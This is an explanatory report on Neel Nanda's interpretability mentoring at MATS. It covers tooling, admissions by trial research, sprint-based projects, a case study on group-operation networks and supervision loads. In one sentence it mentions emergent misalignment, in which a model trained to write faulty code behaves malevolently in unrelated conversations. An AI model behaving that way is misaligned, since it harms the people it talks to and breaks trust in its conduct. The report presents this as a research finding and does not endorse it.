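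Shared tools also fall behind the models that people want to study. Until 2026, TransformerLens contained its own version of every type of model it supported. Researchers could write an experiment once and run it on any of them, but somebody had to rebuild each new type by hand, and any difference from the original could introduce errors. Jonah Larson, the library's main maintainer, admitted that support for new models had "lagged behind the field". Larson explained in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that the new version keeps the original model and attaches hooks to it through an adapter. At its release in April 2026, the new version supported 48 types of model and about 9,000 individual models. Version 2 had supported about 200 models, by an earlier maintainer's count.

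Earlier versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading to simplify some analyses, but version 3 does not. According to the migration guide, researchers whose analysis depends on these adjustments should turn on a compatibility mode. A newcomer who runs an old tutorial notebook in version 3 without this mode can get different activations from those in the tutorial.

Few people are paid to keep the software up to date. The 2025 appeal on Manifund was for $13,000 to employ Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, and his mentee for two months. Nanda, who had long since stopped working on the library, funded those months himself. Larson took over in February 2026 because Meyer had to step back, two months before version 3 came out. Larson is also developing a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, to draft the adapters for new types of model.

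Even a well-maintained library works only on open-weight models, and newcomers mostly have to study the smaller ones. In 2025, Nanda recommended TransformerLens for models of up to about 9 billion parameters and NNsight for larger ones. He also advised against models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, because their size means researchers have to rent more hardware. To find out whether a finding holds in a company's best model, researchers still need someone inside the company to check.

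## Selecting scholars by trial research

Lists and software take no more of a mentor's time when more people use them, but supervision does, so Nanda has to choose whom to supervise. He chooses mostly by watching people do research. Applicants first attempt a small interpretability problem on their own. About thirty of them then spend five weeks in an online training phase, and the eight to ten who do best go on to write a paper with him in the research phase.

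### The application task

In 2023, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 10 hours, and at most 16, on a small open problem and show him their progress. By 2025 he was suggesting about 12 hours, with a limit of 20 and up to two more for an executive summary. Time spent learning the subject beforehand doesn't count toward the limit, so a newcomer can work through a course first. Applicants choose their own problem and can consult a long list of suggestions. They can also submit interpretability research they have already done, but he judges it more strictly.

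Nanda's ideal application teaches him something new. It states a hypothesis, gives evidence for and against it, and explains the result clearly. Besides technical skill, he looks for an interesting choice of problem, good research decisions and scepticism about the applicant's own findings. Applicants can use language models, but he rejects write-ups that read like careless model output.

Other MATS mentors have used different tests. For the winter of 2023–24, one asked applicants for their favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines randomness, continuous change and sudden jumps. MATS also paid the company CodeSignal to test some applicants' general programming ability. Rocket and colleagues report that 40% of the scholars MATS accepted had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. Nanda's admissions process differs enough that he commented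 under *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of the summer 2024 round, to clarify that his stream relied heavily on a work task and held no interviews.

For the summer of 2026, MATS reviewed applicants to most streams centrally before mentors saw them. About 2,200 people applied. A language model graded their materials, and on the track for empirical research MATS combined the grades into one score:

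score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Application data has been a poor guide to how well scholars do once they arrive. MATS (2026) compared it with mentors' later ratings in three earlier rounds and found that it explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The CodeSignal test was a worse guide, since scores had almost no relationship to mentors' ratings among those who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant did outscore a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about three-quarters of the time. The test may still have kept out people who couldn't program, but the ratings can't show this because mentors never rated the applicants they rejected.

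A sample of someone's research should predict how well they will do research better than a programming test does. But Nanda runs his admissions in parallel with MATS's, and the analysis excluded him from its comparisons between streams, so it provides no direct evidence about his research task.

### Five weeks online

The first three weeks of the training phase are part-time preparation. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda did research live in front of the participants, brainstormed open problems with them, and lectured on the field's main techniques and on SAEs. Reading groups worked through papers such as Redwood's study of the John and Mary task, and discussion groups debated questions such as whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. Participants also worked together on research challenges and did a lot of pair programming, in which two people write code together.

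Most of this takes no more of Nanda's time with thirty people than with three. A lecture or live session serves everyone at once, and in pair programming the participants correct each other's mistakes. By 2025, he was describing the three weeks as unstructured and self-driven. Participants decided how to divide their time between talks, papers and small projects of a few days each.

The last two weeks are a full-time research sprint in pairs, and Nanda selects scholars largely on the results. In the winter of 2023–24, the pairs he accepted continued their sprint projects in the research phase. Each scholar therefore started that phase with a familiar partner and a project they had already tested for two weeks. A mentor who selects by interview would still have to arrange both.

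| Round | Training phase | Research phase | Share who advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| Winter 2026 (planned) | about 32 | about 8 | 25% |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | about 32 | about 8 | 25% |

The summer 2026 figures come from *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), a notice from MATS's operations staff. That training phase ran from 2 February to 6 March, and the research phase began nearly three months later, on 1 June.

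The 30 people in the first row don't include 14 auditors, who joined the training phase knowing that they could not advance. Nanda allowed them to do the sprint, but as far as MATS's staff know, none of them did. Some people evidently valued the teaching for its own sake, but the sprint's two weeks of full-time work were probably harder to justify without a place to compete for.

Across MATS that winter, 15% of 429 applicants entered the research phase, but the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. Rocket and colleagues don't identify the mentors at either end. Nanda's trainees had a one-in-three chance of advancing, about the same as applicants to the least selective mentor, but they had already passed one round of selection and had to work for another five weeks.

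The acceptance rate for MATS as a whole fell from 33% in the summer of 2022 to 4.3% in the summer of 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

### What the other trainees gained

Two-thirds or more of the trainees don't advance, so the training phase has to be worth their time as well. After the 2025 training phase for MATS 8.0, that summer's round, Nanda helped 8 to 10 of the people he hadn't chosen to write papers based on their sprint projects. Five found other mentors in the same round of MATS. If that training cohort was about as large as the others, roughly a third or more of the people he didn't choose still wrote a paper. Helping them took some of Nanda's time, but he didn't have to supervise them through a whole research phase.

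Nanda reports that the median participant rates the training phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. This is encouraging, but participants can only guess how valuable the alternative would have been, and people who have just worked hard at something may tend to think it was worthwhile.

Jay Bailey, who made the spreadsheet of Nanda's open problems, was a trainee in the winter of 2022–23 and didn't reach the in-person phase. He told MATS that the training had helped him work out whether he wanted to pursue interpretability long term. Itamar Pres, a trainee the following summer, said he was still "figuring things out" in the sprint but left eager to do more research. MATS published both comments as testimonials, so they are more favourable than a random sample would be. But Bailey's comment points to a benefit that paper counts don't measure, since someone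 can find out in five weeks whether the field suits them before committing years to a doctorate or a job.

### What the process costs

The application takes a lot of unpaid work. If 100 people spend 12 hours each, that is 1,200 hours, or 30 full-time weeks, and most of them are not accepted. Nanda acknowledges this and says he tried to design a task that would be useful to applicants whatever the outcome. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a career in research, though he is less likely to hear from those who regretted it.

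Nanda also warns that some people find the training phase very stressful. Participants know that most of them won't advance, although he thinks they are generally cooperative, partly because they need partners for the sprint. The lack of structure doesn't suit everyone. With one mentor and more than 30 trainees, anyone who needs regular direction will probably get little from him. Most events take place between 5 and 8 pm UK time, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia. People with full-time jobs may also struggle to take part.

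Money has also been an obstacle. Funds were short in the winter of 2023–24, so 15 trainees took part without a stipend, while 24 others received one, which MATS set at $4,800 for the phase. Nanda's more recent training phases have been paid, which should make it easier for people without savings to attend. But the sprint still requires two free weeks, so he is partly selecting for people who can arrange them.

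### Selection as a rival explanation

A third possible reason for the success of Nanda's scholars, besides his mentoring and the nature of the problems, is that this process selected people who were already very good. Somebody who can produce an interesting result in 16 hours, and then outdo most of a strong group in a two-week sprint, would probably write a good paper under any competent mentor. The sprint also closely resembles the work that follows it, so it should be unusually good at picking people who will do well.

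A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that trainees' sprint results and their later research quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *r* between them. The best quarter of the group in the sprint will be about 1.27 standard deviations above the group's average. Their later research should then exceed the average by

expected advantage = 1.27 × *r* standard deviations,

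even if the mentor teaches them nothing. MATS's application data, which explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, correspond to correlations of about 0.28 to 0.58. If the sprint were no more informative than that, the advantage would be between 0.36 and 0.74 standard deviations. At the upper end, the average chosen scholar would do better than about 77% of the training group without any help from Nanda. Two weeks of real research probably predict more than an application form does, and the first task has already removed most of the weaker applicants.

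The best evidence against this explanation is that five of Nanda's eight scholars in MATS 8.0 had little previous experience of mechanistic interpretability. Halfway through the research phase, some of them had already helped to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write faulty code also behaves malevolently in unrelated conversations. Others had explored new ways of interpreting reasoning models. Nanda clearly wasn't just selecting people with a record in the field. His four most recent groups at that time included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders, and nine people who were taking or had recently finished doctorates in machine learning.

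But an engineer or trader who knows nothing about attention heads may still be excellent at programming, statistics and noticing when a result looks wrong. Nanda says he tries to judge potential instead of past achievements, so good selection would give him a group of able beginners. The five had also completed the application task and five weeks of training before the research phase began, so they were no longer quite novices. And the description of their progress comes from Nanda's own appeal for new applicants, where he had good reason to mention his best examples.

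Scholars who were already accomplished provide another kind of evidence, because inexperience can't explain any help they needed. Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels both had several interpretability papers before they joined the stream, and Nanda reports that both say he still added a fair amount of value. If so, his supervision did more than teach beginners the basics, though Conmy now works for him and may not be impartial.

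Nanda also seems to choose different people than MATS would. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 of his trainees who were also in the general pool for the summer of 2026. Fourteen did not pass the central scoring stage, but eight of those 14 (57%) were later ranked by at least one stream among the people it wanted, compared with 19% of all the empirical applicants who reached the final stage. The count may include rankings by Nanda himself, which weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence that trial research finds ability that ordinary applications miss. The scores are also hard to interpret, because MATS describes the 14 as clearly below the cut-off but lists the cut-off as 0.00 and their average score as 2.12.

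The 2026 analysis by MATS found that mentors' ratings of scholars barely changed as the program became harder to enter, with averages between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four rounds from summer 2024 to winter 2026. *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* claims instead that mentors' ratings have consistently increased. Even a flat average would be weak evidence that tougher selection isn't enough to produce better research, since mentors may expect more of scholars as the standard rises.

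A better test would compare the trainees who only just advanced with those who only just missed out. The two groups should be almost equally able, so a large difference in their research a year later would suggest that the research phase had helped. Each round has eight places, so it would take several rounds to collect enough borderline cases. Nanda would also have to account for the help he gives some of the people he turns down. Their papers already suggest that strong trainees can finish a project without a place in the research phase. This fits the selection argument, but these trainees also had five weeks of his training.

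Other mentors could copy the trial, but only if their field has problems that a newcomer can make progress on in 12 to 20 hours. Interpretability has many such problems. In a field where the first informative result takes three months, a mentor would have to choose people by their past work or by interview, and would learn much less about them before taking them on.

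## Short projects with planned stopping points

When experiments give results quickly, people can also abandon a bad project before spending much time on it. In 2025, after supervising more than 20 papers, Nanda advised newcomers to start with projects they could finish or drop within a week, and to work on something for months only if its early results justified it.

### From a few days to a few months

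After learning the basics, newcomers spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, which allows three to six projects if they average three days. The questions needn't be new or important, and nobody else has to see the results. After each project, newcomers spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made and what they would do differently.

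They then move gradually to research sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they decide whether to continue, and Nanda's default is to change direction unless the project looks truly promising. A project that keeps passing this test eventually becomes a paper. The default is meant to keep people from getting stuck in projects they can't bear to give up. Someone who has just worked on an idea for two weeks can usually find a reason not to stop, so they need a good reason to continue.

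### Fast skills first

*A Model of Research Skill*, a post that draws on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, suggests that research is harder to learn than programming because it gives worse feedback. Nanda deals with this by sorting research skills by how quickly people find out whether they did well. Someone who writes and debugs an experiment knows within minutes or hours. Learning to prioritise, or to recognise when a project has failed, takes weeks. Learning to come up with good research ideas takes months, because people rarely know whether they chose a good problem until they have worked on it for a long time.

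Newcomers first practise the skills that give fast feedback because they get far more attempts at them. Someone who runs ten small experiments each working day during four weeks of throwaway projects will have 200 results to learn from. They will have chosen only about six problems, though that is still more than the one they would have chosen if they had spent those weeks starting a long project.

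Newcomers still need a problem to work on before they can choose one well. Nanda advises them to make a small extension to a published paper or ask a mentor for a problem. He calls the ability they lack research taste, meaning judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. *My Research Process*, his 2025 post, compares a mentor's judgements to "supervised data", the labelled examples from which a machine learning model learns. Newcomers can predict what their mentor will think of an idea, then ask and compare. They get feedback in minutes instead of months, but they learn only what the mentor thinks, which may be wrong.

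In the sprint stage, newcomers begin to practise choosing their own problems. Nanda suggests spending an hour writing down at least 20 ideas before judging any of them. He warns that novices often become confident in a research direction before they can tell when an idea is bad. He thinks people benefit from being wrong once or twice about an idea they were sure of, and in a throwaway project they lose only a few days to the mistake.

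### Exploration, understanding and distillation

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) divides the work after choosing a problem into exploration, understanding and distillation. During exploration, researchers don't yet know what to ask. They may start with something as vague as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat. They run many quick experiments, plot the data in different ways and keep a document of the most interesting results. Nanda says exploration often takes more than half of a project, and he told The Inside View that such undirected work had been his most productive kind of research.

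Exploration has its own stopping rule. Anyone who has learned nothing in two hours should try another approach, and after two or three failed approaches it's fine to pick another problem. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck at this stage because they believe they should already have a hypothesis and a plan, so they feel they are failing when they are still exploring.

The understanding stage begins when researchers can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. They might narrow the vague question about chat training to whether the model stores a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the message. They then look for experiments whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true, compare their methods with simple alternatives, and check for bugs. They may return to exploration if they get an odd result.

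In the distillation stage, scholars reduce the project to a few claims and collect enough evidence to convince a sceptical reader. Nanda usually tells his scholars to start this stage a month before a conference deadline, because people often notice missing experiments only when they write. In a research phase of 10 to 12 weeks, that leaves six to eight weeks to find a question and answer it.

### A follow-up to modular addition

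One of the earliest papers from Nanda's stream shows how a finished result can give a newcomer a question of the right size. Nanda's analysis of modular addition had explained a case of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later suddenly gets new ones right. His explanation also covered modular subtraction, multiplication and division. But the researchers who discovered grokking had also trained networks to combine permutations of five items, and Nanda had no idea how a network could do that.

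A permutation is a reordering, and applying one after another gives a permutation too. The 120 permutations of five items form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. The rule must also satisfy a few other conditions, such as that every member has one that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113, the task Nanda had already explained.

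Nanda described the puzzle to people at a party. Two of them, Joe Benton and Sam Marks, suspected that the answer involved representation theory, which describes the members of a mathematical group as matrices. Marks later sent Nanda a first version of an algorithm. Bilal Chughtai, a scholar in an early round of MATS, took on the project. He started with small networks, a task whose right answers were all known, the methods from Nanda's earlier analysis, and a specific hypothesis to test.

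In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network uses a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. The network would combine a and b in three steps.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal.

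The score is highest when c = ab, because the matrices then cancel to the identity matrix. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes

2 cos(ω(a + b − c)),

where ω is the angle that represents one unit. For 3 + 2 modulo 4, with ω equal to a quarter turn, the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 2, 0 and −2, so the network picks 1. Nanda's earlier explanation was therefore a special case of the new algorithm.

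Chughtai studied one network for permutations of five items in detail. Of its 128 neurons, 119 used the standard representation, which is made of four-by-four matrices. Another seven used the sign representation, a single number that records whether a permutation consists of an even or odd number of swaps, and the last two never activated. The scores that the algorithm predicts for these two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. When Chughtai removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to ρ(ab) in the standard representation, the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for random guessing.

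He then automated the analysis and applied it to seven groups and two kinds of network, with four random starting points for each combination. This let the team test universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and algorithms. They concluded that every network used the algorithm but differed in which representations it learned, how many, and in what order.

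Chughtai and colleagues report that Chughtai wrote the code, ran all the experiments and wrote the paper. Lawrence Chan helped to frame and edit it, and Nanda supervised the project and completed the algorithm from Marks's version. Chughtai did the work that gives fast feedback and took both the question and the central idea from others, much as Nanda would recommend two years later. But the paper doesn't record whether Chughtai worked in sprints.

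### The dispute over the algorithm

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, December 2023) repeated the experiment for permutations of five and six items and reported a different algorithm. It argued that the neurons respond to cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that a group can be divided into. For example, the 24 permutations of five items that put item 5 in place 1 form a coset.

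A neuron can detect this block by adding two numbers. The first is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether the first permutation moves item 5 to place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the second permutation fills place 1 from place 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The total is 0 only when the two places match, which means item 5 ends up in place 1. For example, if the first permutation moves item 5 to place 2 and the second moves the contents of place 2 to place 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second moves the contents of place 4 instead, the total is −4 and item 5 ends up elsewhere. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of item and place, the network can identify any of the 120 permutations without multiplying matrices.

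The neurons in these networks turn negative totals into 0, so a single neuron can't distinguish a total of −4 from a true match, and the network needs others with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues reasoned that neurons that kept the size of the total and ignored its sign would work better. When they made this change to 128 trained networks, the average loss fell from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. They saw no reason to expect this improvement if the networks were using the matrix algorithm.

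Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both explanations. For example, if a network counts how many cosets two permutations share, its outputs will correlate with the scores in step 3. They found evidence of matrix multiplication only in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. That was also the only case in which Chughtai's team had worked out in detail how the neurons multiply, so their explanation was weakest at the step in dispute.

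Nanda had heard about a rebuttal when he told The Inside View in an interview that the algorithm "might have just been completely wrong". He hadn't read it and was leaving Chughtai to find out whether it was right. The rebuttal was probably an early version of the coset work, since a podcast directory's entry for *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking (2023)* dates the interview to September. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

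The coset explanation was also incomplete. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, who did part of their research at MATS, found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that both teams had correctly described individual neurons. Each neuron used a single representation and also responded to cosets. But neither team had explained precisely how the neurons work together.

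Wu and colleagues tested explanations by turning each one into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy without trying every input. A good explanation should produce a high minimum and a fast program. They trained 100 networks on permutations of five items. The program based on the coset explanation gave a minimum of 0% for every network. The program based on their own explanation gave at least 95% for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input, but roughly 0% for about half, so they claimed to understand only about half of the networks. A minimum of 0% doesn't prove an explanation wrong, since the program may have relied on overly pessimistic assumptions.

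Wu and colleagues also ran Stander's team's experiments on a network for which the coset explanation couldn't be true, and got results in the same direction. The experiments that had persuaded Stander's team were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. The new explanation did account for something Chughtai's team had left unexplained, why networks learned the standard representation much more often than another representation of the same size. A complete circuit for the standard representation needs at least 25 neurons, while one for the other needs 100.

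Later papers studied how training produces these networks. *Sequential Group Composition (2026)* describes simplified networks that learn a group's representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the input encodes the group. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that training drives each neuron in a similar network toward a single representation. For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as modular addition, they showed that each neuron almost always ends up with the representation that was strongest in it at the start. In 2023, Chughtai's team had suggested looking for such early signs. But the proof is for neurons that square their input, so it doesn't settle how the original networks combine permutations.

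### What short projects cost

Short projects risk shallow checking. Chughtai's team checked their explanation with several kinds of evidence and many networks, but their experiments mostly compared the algorithm with noise, and never with another algorithm that would produce similar results. An experiment can't rule out an alternative that nobody has thought of. More time might have helped. Stander's team wrote that they noticed the cosets only after looking closely at individual neurons, which is easy to skip when the outputs already fit the hypothesis. However, Stander's team spent a lot of effort on the problem and still claimed to have completely reverse engineered the networks. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to verify an explanation than of a fault particular to short projects.

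Corrections also depend on someone returning to a finished question. Wu and colleagues published their account 20 months after the original paper, and few papers by scholars are likely to be examined so closely. In 2025 Nanda wrote that he was sure at least one paper he had co-authored in the previous year or two was substantially false.

Short projects also favour small results that are easy to publish. Nanda warns that people who aim for a conference paper from the start may choose questions because they look good, and collect the evidence that reviewers like instead of finding out what is true. Scholars have strong reasons to do this, because a public paper is their best credential for getting a job and they have only a few months to write one. The advice to borrow a problem also encourages small results. A small extension of a published paper is a good exercise for one person, but when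 many people write them, the field can fill with minor papers, as happened with SAEs. Nanda tells people to publish negative results as well, and says he thinks better of a careful negative result than of a poorly supported positive one. If employers and reviewers agreed, scholars would have less reason to keep looking for something positive in a failed project.

The most serious drawback may be that some problems never get attempted. For example, a theory of how to divide a network into parts might need a year of work before anyone could tell whether it was succeeding. After two weeks there would be nothing to justify another sprint, so someone who followed the default would drop it.

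In return, early stopping saves a lot of time on ideas that don't work. Suppose that a share *p* of someone's ideas would make good papers, that each sprint lasts *s* weeks, and that sprints expose every bad idea but also lead the person to drop a good one with probability *q*. Before finding a project to finish, they will spend on average

*s* × (1 / (*p*(1 − *q*)) − 1) weeks

on ideas they abandon. If a quarter of the ideas are good and a sprint takes two weeks, this comes to 6 weeks when sprints never reject a good idea, and 14 weeks when they reject half of them. Someone who spent ten weeks on every idea before judging it would lose 30 weeks on average. Sprints would save time unless they rejected more than three-quarters of the good ideas.

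These numbers are invented, but the advantage is probably real for questions that a few days of experiments can clarify. For a question that shows no progress for six months, *q* is close to 1, and a mentor who wants scholars to work on it has to exempt them from the rule.

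## Supervising many projects at once

Scholars who decide every week or two whether to continue a project need advice about as often. Nanda gives it in one weekly meeting per project and lets the scholars handle most of what happens between meetings. In 2023, he told The Inside View that he had nine mentees, whom he met in the evenings, outside his job at DeepMind. He called himself a fairly hands-off mentor, though not an extreme one, and was pleasantly surprised by how much good research came from "two hours a week from me per project". By 2025 he had settled on about eight scholars working in pairs. Each pair met with him once a week for 90 minutes and could message him between meetings.

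### The weekly arithmetic

Suppose a mentor has *n* scholars in teams of *g* and meets each team for *h* hours a week. The meetings then take

(*n* / *g*) × *h* hours a week.

For Nanda's eight scholars in pairs, this is (8 / 2) × 1.5 = 6 hours, which fits into one working day. In a 2023 interview, he didn't say how many projects his nine mentees had. His total then would have been 10 hours if they formed four pairs and one worked alone, or 18 hours if they all worked alone.

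The table compares this with the figures for all of MATS in the winter of 2023–24, when mentors spent a median of 2 hours and a mean of 3 hours a week with each scholar.

| Arrangement for eight scholars | Hours per project | Mentor's weekly total |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, Nanda's routine | 1.5 | 6 |
| Pairs, MATS median | 2 | 8 |
| Pairs, MATS mean | 3 | 12 |
| Working alone, MATS median | 2 | 16 |
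| Working alone, MATS mean | 3 | 24 |

The comparison is rough because the MATS figures are scholars' estimates, which may include messages that Nanda's 90 minutes leaves out. Two people who sat in the same two-hour meeting may also each have reported two hours. Taken at face value, the figures mean his scholars get at least three-quarters of the median contact, which is a little low but not unusual. Nanda saves time mostly by supervising scholars in pairs. At the MATS median, eight people working alone would take 16 hours of a mentor's time. Pairing them cuts this to 8, and Nanda's shorter meetings save another 2.

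Other mentors also supervised teams. New York University's Alignment Research Group, which mentored in the same winter round, told applicants to expect a small team for each project and a one-hour meeting each week. According to Rocket and colleagues, it also offered occasional individual meetings, detailed comments on drafts, and replies to messages, usually within two days. As described, this is less meeting time per project than Nanda gives.

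Six hours is a minimum, because Nanda also reads drafts, and scholars from the previous round often stay on for an extension to finish their papers. In some rounds he also helps trainees he didn't choose. The interviewer had heard that a one-hour call with Nanda at the end of the day tended to last two hours because he enjoyed it. But even if he spends twice as long, 12 hours is still less than the 16 that eight separate projects would take at the MATS median.

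Each pair meets with their mentor for a total of 18 hours over a 12-week research phase. If both people work 40 hours a week, they put in 960 hours between them, or about 53 hours for each hour with their mentor.

### What a mentor can add in 90 minutes

Nanda thinks this works because research taste takes a long time to learn but very little time to use. Scholars may need three days to write and run an experiment, but an experienced researcher can look at the plan beforehand and notice within a minute that two rival explanations predict the same result. If the scholars then change the plan, they save three days of work.

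He describes his job as lending scholars his taste while they develop their own. He helps them choose a problem and decide which promising direction to follow first. When they have a hypothesis, he suggests cleaner experiments and other explanations for their results, and tells them whether the evidence is strong enough yet. He also points them to papers and techniques they have missed, so they don't spend a month repeating existing work.

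An outsider probably helps most with the decision to stop a project. The scholars have put weeks into it and their mentor hasn't, so the mentor finds it easier to recommend giving up. Nanda considers pushing scholars to change direction one of the most valuable things a mentor can do.

Some of the benefit of supervision has little to do with the mentor's expertise. Nanda writes that when he began supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly check-in made. Scholars have to explain what they did that week, and someone notices if they did nothing. He told The Inside View that he tries to make research less miserable than it is for independent researchers, partly by being interested in how it turns out. By his account, past scholars found him good at picking holes in their work and coming up with ideas, but also fairly blunt, and he expected them to work independently.

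In a weekly meeting, the mentor sees only what the scholars choose to bring, and scholars who misunderstand a suggestion may spend a week on the wrong thing before anyone notices. Nanda advises mentees to repeat back in their own words what they think the mentor said and ask for corrections, which takes a minute or two. This can't help when the mentor has missed something too, as happened when Nanda and Chughtai tested their account of permutation networks without considering cosets.

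Nanda doesn't think everyone could keep up his routine. He suspects he can enjoy talking to nine mentees after a day's work because he is very extroverted. He recalled that Evan Hubinger, the original mentor at MATS, had earlier agreed to supervise seven people and planned to do it on Fridays, which would leave a little over an hour for each in an eight-hour day.

### Partners, peers and research managers

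The other 53 hours go better if scholars can get help from someone besides their mentor, and a project partner is the easiest person to ask. Partners can check each other's code and argue about a strange graph on the day it appears instead of waiting for the meeting. They can also share a mistaken idea or fall out with each other, and a mentor who sees them for 90 minutes a week may not notice.

Peers outside the project also matter. When Rocket and colleagues asked scholars at the end of the winter 2023–24 round what had been most valuable, 38% chose mentorship and half of the others chose the cohort of peers. One scholar, whose mentor was remote, did the project "mostly alone with the help of others", some of whom the mentor had introduced.

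MATS employs research managers to take over other parts of a mentor's job. Before the autumn of 2023, its staff offered optional sessions on planning, productivity and careers. They didn't usually talk to the mentors, and two scholars in the same stream could see different staff members, so nobody could notice when both had the same problem.

That autumn, MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who was mentoring scholars in their extension. A member of staff held a compulsory meeting with each of his scholars every week and asked four questions:

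- How is the project going?
- What are the main bottlenecks?
- Have your computing needs changed?
- Do you have any feedback for Ethan?

The manager condensed the answers into a weekly report for Perez, who said the notes provided "almost all of the value" of his own individual check-ins and wished MATS had started this sooner. MATS then made research management its main form of support for the winter round.

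A manager can ask these questions without knowing much about the research. Scholars may also be more willing to tell a manager that they are struggling, because their mentor helps decide whether they can stay in the programme. One mentor learned through a research manager that the scholars would prefer individual meetings to group ones, and switched. This probably improved the supervision, but it would also have taken more of the mentor's time.

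The later survey results are good, though less striking than Perez's verdict.

| | Scholars | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending research management (mean) | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Extra work accomplished (median) | 10% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained over 10 weeks (median) | 10 | 4 |
| Productive hours gained over 10 weeks (mean) | 21 | 8.9 |
| Grant they would accept instead (median) | $1,000 | $3,000 |

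The answers don't fit together well. Ten hours is only 2.5% of a 400-hour research phase, yet the median scholar said they accomplished 10% more. A manager who talks a scholar out of a bad plan could improve the scholar's output without adding hours, but the respondents may also have been guessing.

Research management saved the median mentor 24 minutes a week, or four hours over ten weeks. Nanda spends 15 hours on a pair of scholars in that time, so four hours would be far too little to take on another pair. Mentors still put a fairly high price on the service, and some who had gained no hours would have wanted money to give it up. They seem to have valued what they learned about their scholars more than the time. Rocket and colleagues argue that research management could let mentors take more people, and it might if scholars would otherwise ask their mentors for this help. But 57% of mentors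 said they probably wouldn't have spent the extra time themselves, so for their scholars the managers added support more than they replaced it.

Managers can't easily replace a mentor's research judgement. Of the mentors who had a manager, 40% said that more research experience would make the manager better at the job, and MATS planned to look for that experience in its next hires. One experienced scholar, who worked alone, saw little use in meetings with a manager. Managers helped other scholars with different kinds of problems. One realised, while talking to his manager about what was slowing him down, that he was almost constantly short of sleep.

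### Distant mentors

Scholars in the winter round rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, so most were satisfied. The complaints Rocket and colleagues published are mostly about mentors who had little involvement in the project. One scholar, whose mentor was remote, met with the mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes in the last two or three weeks and spent most of that time reporting progress. The mentor was kind but gave almost no help with the project in messages. Another scholar had two mentors. One wanted to write code without discussing the larger questions, and the other left the direction so open that the scholar felt "mostly on my own".

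By contrast, one of the most satisfied scholars had a mentor who read daily updates, sent new ideas several times a week and helped write the paper. Another was sure that the research would have been far less valuable without the mentor's advice on direction. These comments are anonymous and come from the whole programme, so they can't be used to compare Nanda with other mentors. They do suggest that giving a progress report in a short meeting is a poor use of both people's time. A research manager can collect the report beforehand and leave the meeting for decisions.

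Almost all mentors (95%) expected that taking on another scholar would slow their own research, but only 20% said it would have reduced the time they gave their other scholars. Most mentors were therefore protecting their own research when they limited how many scholars they took, and their existing scholars would have lost less from an addition than one might infer from the caps.

Nanda avoided part of this conflict in 2023 by mentoring in his spare time. He also thought mentoring helped his career. He was trying to take a larger role in leading DeepMind's interpretability team, and advising several projects taught him to generate ideas for other people and make them more effective. Mentors in the winter round also estimated that their mentoring had improved by 18% on average. One had previously felt ready to supervise only one or two interns, but now planned to supervise two or three the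 next summer. If that is typical, a programme that recruits new mentors also increases the number of people each of them can supervise later.

### AI agents and the limits of execution

Nanda's routine assumes that scholars can do the work while someone else supplies much of the judgement. Recent experiments with AI agents test part of this assumption, because agents can now do the engineering in a research project but have no mentor unless someone provides one.

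In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it started with. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of language model credit, rented graphics processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

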